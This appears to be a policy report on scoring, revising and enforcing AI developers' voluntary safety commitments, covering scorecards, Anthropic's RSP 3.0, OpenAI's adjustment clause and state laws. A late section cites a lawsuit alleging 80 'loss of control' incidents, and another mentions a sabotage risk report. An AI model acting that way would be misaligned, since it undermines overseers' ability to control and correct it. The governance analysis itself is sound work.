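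A scorer also needs a rule for commitments that don't apply. Anthropic's models did not produce audio or images, so the company by default received all four points for labelling such content. If the scorers had excluded those indicators, Anthropic would have met 20 of 26 and scored 77% instead of 80%.

### How weighting changes a ranking

In the White House study, Google met 23 indicators and Microsoft met 22, but Microsoft is ahead if every commitment, rather than every indicator, counts equally.

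| Commitment | Indicators | Google met | Microsoft met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The other three commitments | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| **Score with equal indicators** | | **77%** | **73%** |
| **Score with equal commitments** | | **72%** | **74%** |

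If every commitment counts equally, one indicator on public reporting is worth a seventh of that commitment's score, while one on rewards for outsiders is worth half. Microsoft's extra point on rewards therefore counts three and a half times as much as Google's extra point on reporting. The average score for all 16 companies also falls from 53% to 49%.

Neither method is neutral. Counting indicators equally gives the most weight to whichever commitment the drafters wrote in most detail. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators because the White House text lists many things a report should contain, not because anyone decided that reporting matters more than security.

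The choice of weights also affects which company ranks first. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24. One of the eight commitments covers both using AI to address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, and educating students and workers. OpenAI met two of that commitment's three indicators and Anthropic met none. A scorer interested only in safety might leave it out, and Anthropic would then lead 24 to 23.

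A scorer should therefore choose the weights before collecting evidence, or it may be tempted to choose weights that produce the winner it expects. It should also publish the unweighted answers so that readers with other priorities can calculate their own totals. If two companies swap ranks under another reasonable set of weights, calling them tied is safer.

### Why scorers disagree about the same company

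The White House study is one of the few to score companies against promises they made, while others use a standard the scorer chose. An early one of these was a rapid review by LCFI, a research centre in Cambridge, which scored companies' published safety policies in percentages (Amazon got 58%) and made its full scoring spreadsheet public.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, produced a more detailed academic grading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, it gives a score, quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company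 on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve substantially by copying one another.

These scores measure what companies have promised, not whether they kept their promises. A company that scores 18% may have done everything its framework requires, because a vague framework requires little. Stelling and colleagues also found that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. SaferAI has continued to rate frameworks, with an update in July 2026.

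The AI Safety Index is broader. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators in six domains to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included press reports and a company survey as well as companies' own documents. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise and decided how to weight each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

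Expert judgement can catch things a checklist would miss. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, individual grades are confidential and the weights vary between reviewers, so outsiders can't trace a grade to the evidence as they can in the SaferAI and White House studies. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are true.

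Responding to the survey may also affect the ranking. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The five companies that responded took the top five places. Companies with more safety work to report may be more willing to answer, and their answers give reviewers more to credit. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which responded, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud on a scale that runs to 4.3, so credit for responding could account for its position.

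The four main scorers compare as follows:

| Scorer | What it grades | Weights | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept the 2023 commitments | Equal for every indicator | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| AI Lab Watch | What companies do about extreme risks | Published, from 6% to 27% per category | Anthropic 27%, DeepSeek 1% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What safety frameworks contain | Set for each criterion | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
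| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, policies and track record | Chosen by each reviewer within a domain | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |

These differences help explain why Microsoft scored 73% in the White House study but 3% on AI Lab Watch. Six of its 22 points in the White House study came from labelling AI-generated content and from work on education and society's greatest challenges, which none of AI Lab Watch's seven categories covers. AI Lab Watch gives the most weight to risk assessment, where Microsoft scored 1%. Microsoft also did badly on the most similar indicators in the White House study. It got credit for internal red-teaming, but not for external red-teaming, covering all the listed risks, or publishing safety evaluations.

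The scales differ as well. In the White House study, a company got a full point for meeting a minimum standard. AI Lab Watch gives a percentage of what it thinks a company should be doing, so a modest first step earns little. Meta's scores of 67% and 5% differ for similar reasons. Microsoft could truthfully cite the 73% as evidence that it visibly kept most of its 2023 promises, and a critic could use the 3% to argue that those promises left out most of what matters for extreme risks.

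Agreement between scorers can be misleading too. Anthropic came first in three of the four exercises, but the exercises are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, and it used AI Lab Watch's records to grade technical research. An error in that shared evidence could appear in more than one ranking. The rankings also do not show that a company's models are safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute's index does not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

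### Why an average can hide a decline

Anthropic received an overall grade of C+ in the previous edition of the AI Safety Index and again in July 2026. In between, it weakened its promise to pause development unilaterally, making any pause depend partly on what its competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade of any company for its safety framework, a B-.

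The overall grade may be a fair summary, since Anthropic's framework is still more detailed than its rivals'. But the grade doesn't show that the company weakened its promise on pausing, which someone checking a no-regression commitment on pausing would need to know.

Letter grades can also exaggerate a change. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+.

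The same problem arises with percentages. Suppose a monitor scores the invented Company A in four areas at the baseline date and again a year later:

| Area | Baseline | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 60% | 80% |
| Incident reporting | 70% | 85% |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | 50% | 65% |
| Security of model weights | 90% | 60% |
| **Average** | **67.5%** | **72.5%** |

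If a company's average score rises by 5 points while its security score falls by 30, the company has kept a promise that only its average won't fall, and could announce an improvement. But better incident reporting doesn't make stolen model weights less dangerous. The monitor of a no-regression commitment therefore has to judge each item separately, unless the signatories have agreed in advance which gains can make up for which losses.

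Judging item by item produces more false alarms because scorers are inconsistent. If next year's scorer disagreed with this year's as often as the two White House scorers first disagreed with each other, about seven of a company's 30 answers would change even if the company had done nothing differently, and some of those changes would look like regressions. As with tests on models, the best protection is to have the same people judge the old and the new evidence. For measured rates, the monitor can use a non-inferiority test instead.

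The indicators used to judge regression also have to stay the same. The 2026 index has 35 indicators from the previous edition and two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, and its panel gained a member. These changes are sensible for an index that tries to keep up with the industry, but they can change a company's grade for reasons unrelated to its conduct. A monitor can add indicators as long as it judges regression only on the original ones.

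A scoring rule for Company A might read:

The monitor will score every indicator in Annex B at the baseline date and again each January. The same two people will score both sets of evidence, and a third will settle disagreements. They will record each indicator as improved, unchanged, declined or no longer shown. If an indicator is no longer shown, the monitor will record a decline unless Company A supplies evidence within 20 business days. An improvement in one indicator does not offset a decline in another. The monitor will publish the result for each indicator, with its reasons and the company's reply.

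The "no longer shown" category covers a company that used to publish its test results and has stopped. Its testing may be as good as before, but the monitor can no longer tell, and only the company can easily show that it is. The 20 days also give the company a chance to send sensitive evidence to the monitor privately.

The annex should separate the most important indicators from the rest. If 30 indicators counted equally, a broken website link would matter as much as the loss of a security team. The drafter could mark perhaps eight or ten indicators for which any decline breaks the commitment, and have the monitor only report declines in the others.

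## Changing a commitment, and what follows a breach

A developer about to break a commitment can avoid a breach by rewriting the commitment first. A pledge can't ban all changes, because tests go out of date and researchers discover risks the drafters never considered. The pledge therefore needs rules on how signatories may change their commitments, and signatories need to know what could happen if they break one.

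### Telling a revision from a regression

To check whether a revision weakens a commitment, a monitor can start by applying the old and new texts to the same cases. Suppose Company A wants to replace one test for biological weapons risk with another. The monitor lists situations the company might face, such as an ambiguous test result or a rival's release of a similar model, and works out what each text would require. If the new text never allows anything that the old one prohibited, the commitment is no weaker. If it does, the company has to explain why.

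New evidence that a safeguard doesn't reduce the risk is a good reason to drop it. A company that says only that the safeguard is expensive, or that rivals do without it, may be right, but it hasn't shown that the public would be as safe without it. Anthropic draws a similar line in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it promises to try to avoid making its published safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

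Some revisions are hard to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the testing worse. That reason is plausible, and the company was open about the delay. But it doubled the interval after missing a deadline, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

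### Rules for changing the text

Advance notice of a change gives staff and outsiders time to object. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish the text of any change before it took effect. Since February 2026 it has promised to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so it can now announce a change on the day it takes effect.

Published reasons are more useful when readers can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic's version history lists a marked-up comparison for each of the small updates (2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) but none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, though the company did publish a long explanation of it. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so a pledge should require a table that puts each old commitment beside its replacement.

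The monitor's opinion matters because a company otherwise judges its own revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. A pledge could give its monitor a veto, but fewer companies would sign. A milder rule would require the board to read and respond to the monitor's published opinion before voting.

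The last rule is that no change should apply to a model already under assessment. Two of Anthropic's revisions show why:

- Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed one of the company's security standards, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated that standard the same month. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.
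- On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later and kept only a higher one.

Neither case proves that Anthropic changed a rule so that a model would pass, and it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. But a freeze on rule changes would prevent the question from arising.

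A revision clause for Company A could read as follows, with placeholder numbers:

> Company A will publish any proposed change to its commitments at least 60 days before the change takes effect, with its reasons and a table showing what replaces each existing commitment. Within 30 days, the monitor will publish its opinion on whether the change weakens any commitment. The board will answer that opinion in public before it votes. No change will apply to a model already in training or testing on the day the change is proposed. Company A may strengthen a commitment without notice.

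A company that follows all these steps has changed its promise openly. If the new promise is weaker, the monitor should still record a regression.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of this safety framework in September 2023. It matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

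Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. During training, Anthropic would compare a new model with the existing one that required ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable and that security was not in place, Anthropic would pause training until it was. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

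Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in two situations, and only for "highly capable" models. The term currently covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table shows how each version applies to a model whose safeguards fall short.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
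|---|---|---|
| The model is highly capable and no rival will soon have one | Pause | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| The model is highly capable and every rival with a similar one has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| The model is highly capable and a rival with a similar one has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No duty to delay |
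| The model could help experts make new biological weapons but is not highly capable | Pause until stronger safeguards, not yet defined, are in place | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with no duty to delay |

The promise is weaker in the last two rows. The third row probably matters most, because several companies now compete at the frontier and one careless rival is enough to remove the duty. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report that justifies the decision.

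Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

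Its main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

Critics answer that the old promise was useful even if Anthropic never paused. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach and would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. If the company instead reports that the risk is too high and defends the release, it will probably attract less attention. Critics also object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. If it always depended on what rivals did, the company could have said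 so in the main text instead of a footnote.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to a more favourable view, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. That is a reason to prefer an honest weak promise to a false strong one. It does not make the new promise as strong as the old. The verdict depends on the baseline a pledge uses:

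| Baseline | Has Anthropic fallen below it? |
|---|---|
| The previous text | Yes, on pausing and on future security |
| The text of September 2023 | Yes, and by more, because the original exception covered only an "extreme emergency" |
| The strongest text so far on each subject | Yes, although this baseline would now also protect the new risk reports |
| Safeguards in use | No, since Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
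| Measured performance | The text cannot show this; someone would have to test the models |
| Remaining risk | Disputed |

Anthropic's promise has weakened in stages since 2023. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of its policy, and in the third it made the promise's dependence on rivals part of the main policy. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, while Anthropic believes the world could be less safe if it paused alone. Testing Anthropic's own models cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what rivals would do during a pause.

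Overall, version 3.0 weakens Anthropic's commitments, but the policy contains no evidence that the company's safeguards have weakened. The new version also adds valuable regular reports on overall risk, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. So a company can slow down without having firmly promised to, but without such a promise outsiders have no grounds for complaint if it doesn't.

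### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment in public
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
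- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Requiring public acknowledgement is a strength, since OpenAI cannot use the clause in secret without breaking its own rule. The last condition still allows a large drop in protection. If the rival's filters stop 40% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI's could fall to 41% and still be more protective. Only the third condition would prevent that, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself and could argue that its own contribution to the risk is small once a dangerous rival system is available.

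The clause probably still stands, though OpenAI is replacing the document that contains it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the current framework. In November, OpenAI described new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), but these don't establish whether the rewrite keeps the clause. Anyone relying on the clause should check the latest framework first.

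### Promises that depend on rivals

Both policies are conditional commitments, in which a company's duty depends on what others do. An example shows the problem these commitments address. Two companies each decide whether to take an expensive precaution, and the invented numbers show how well each company does.

| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
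| **A skips it** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by skipping the precaution whatever B does. If B takes the precaution, A gets 4 by skipping it rather than 3, and if B skips it, A gets 1 rather than 0. The same is true for B, so both skip it and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both took it.

An unconditional promise by A doesn't help, since B can still skip the precaution and get a payoff of 4. If A instead promises to take the precaution only while B does, B's lasting choice is between 3 if both take it and 1 if neither does, so B does better by cooperating. This works only if A quickly notices when B stops. If A takes six months to find out, B gets 4 for those six months, which may be long enough to win the market.

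Companies often won't know what their rivals are doing, so it also matters which rule applies by default. OpenAI's clause keeps safeguards high until the company confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so the looser rule applies when it is unsure.

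Version 3.0 also has a conditional promise to strengthen safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this promise. A pledge could turn it into a rule that gives signatories six months to adopt any low-cost safeguard another signatory has shown to work, or explain why they haven't.

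OpenAI has since called for shared standards that would apply to every developer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. They would be based partly on perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code that outsiders cannot check, according to InfoCom, so a rival deciding whether to keep its own commitments would want better evidence.

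Two companies that each promise to act if the other does can both wait forever without breaking their word. A conditional clause therefore needs a starting date and someone to announce it, as well as a floor that applies whatever rivals do:

> Company A will apply the safeguards in Annex C from the day the monitor confirms that Companies B and C have made the same commitment. If the monitor finds that either has stopped applying them, Company A may suspend its own after 30 days' public notice. It will always apply at least the safeguards in Annex D.

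### Publicity, staff and customers

Most pledges have no penalties, so for many breaches the only response is bad publicity. Publicity works best when the breach is easy to explain, and a missed deadline is easier to explain than a decline in one indicator out of 30. Bad publicity also fades, and a company can reduce it by announcing a change itself and explaining why.

Employees can have more influence because developers compete hard for them. Dario Amodei, in an essay quoted by thezvi, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi points out that candidates have a reason to tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, so this is weak evidence of their motives. A company that broke its word could also lose employees over it. City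 AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* notes reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic partly because of changes to its safety policy. But those reports are second-hand, and one departure is little evidence of whether others would follow.

Customers can push a company to keep a restriction or to drop it. Amodei says they sometimes reward responsible practices. But in the week Anthropic released version 3.0, the US defence secretary was threatening to end its Pentagon contracts because it would not accept new terms for military use of its models. So a company may lose more business by keeping a restriction than by dropping it.

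### Action by the FTC and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that a broken safety promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions before treating it as deception. A company that openly revised its promise before acting differently would be harder to accuse of deception, which is another reason revision rules matter.

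The Cato Institute asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. Drafters could answer this in advance. An audit should not protect a company that hid evidence from the auditor.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. This is not evidence that a company has breached a pledge, because an investigation is not a finding, and one that covers a whole industry need not start from any particular broken promise.

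California and New York attach legal duties to safety frameworks. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

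New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Drafters should check both laws for amendments before relying on these details.

SB 53 makes it risky for a company to ignore its framework but does not stop the company from weakening it. The company can publish the change after making it, and nobody has to agree with the justification. A no-regression commitment would therefore add a limit on weakening that the law lacks.

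California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He also alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. These allegations about OpenAI's conduct could support a claim that it failed to follow its own framework, but they could also support claims unrelated to any promise. A monitor would need to read the legal claims in the complaint before treating the case as enforcement of a commitment.

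### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Some evidence fits this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties, so breaking the voluntary framework does not automatically breach the legal one. thezvi complains that Anthropic has written one framework for SB 53 and another "for real". Anthropic also describes its new safety goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

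Differences in scope could also explain the separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in California and the European Union, applies to models above legal thresholds for computing power. The company's voluntary framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI announced the legal document, it said that the voluntary one remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If fear of liability were the main influence, OpenAI would have had good reason to withdraw those extra promises. Anthropic cited competition, unclear thresholds and slow governments when it weakened its promise on pausing, though a company might not admit to fearing lawsuits.

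The effect probably depends on what creates the liability. If a law punishes only broken promises, a company can avoid liability by promising nothing. That does not work if the law makes companies pay for harm caused by carelessness, and keeping a safety promise may then help a company show that it took care. Amodei argues for this second kind of liability, alongside regulation, and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from it. A law can also set the minimum content of a framework, as SB 53 does to some extent, so that companies cannot avoid liability by publishing an empty one.

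Drafters of a voluntary pledge have less power, but they can set different consequences for different breaches. A company that promptly reports a missed target and fixes the problem could face only a public record of the breach. One that conceals a failure or makes a false statement to the monitor could lose its place among the signatories. Companies would then have less reason to avoid ambitious promises, because the penalty for an honest failure would be small.
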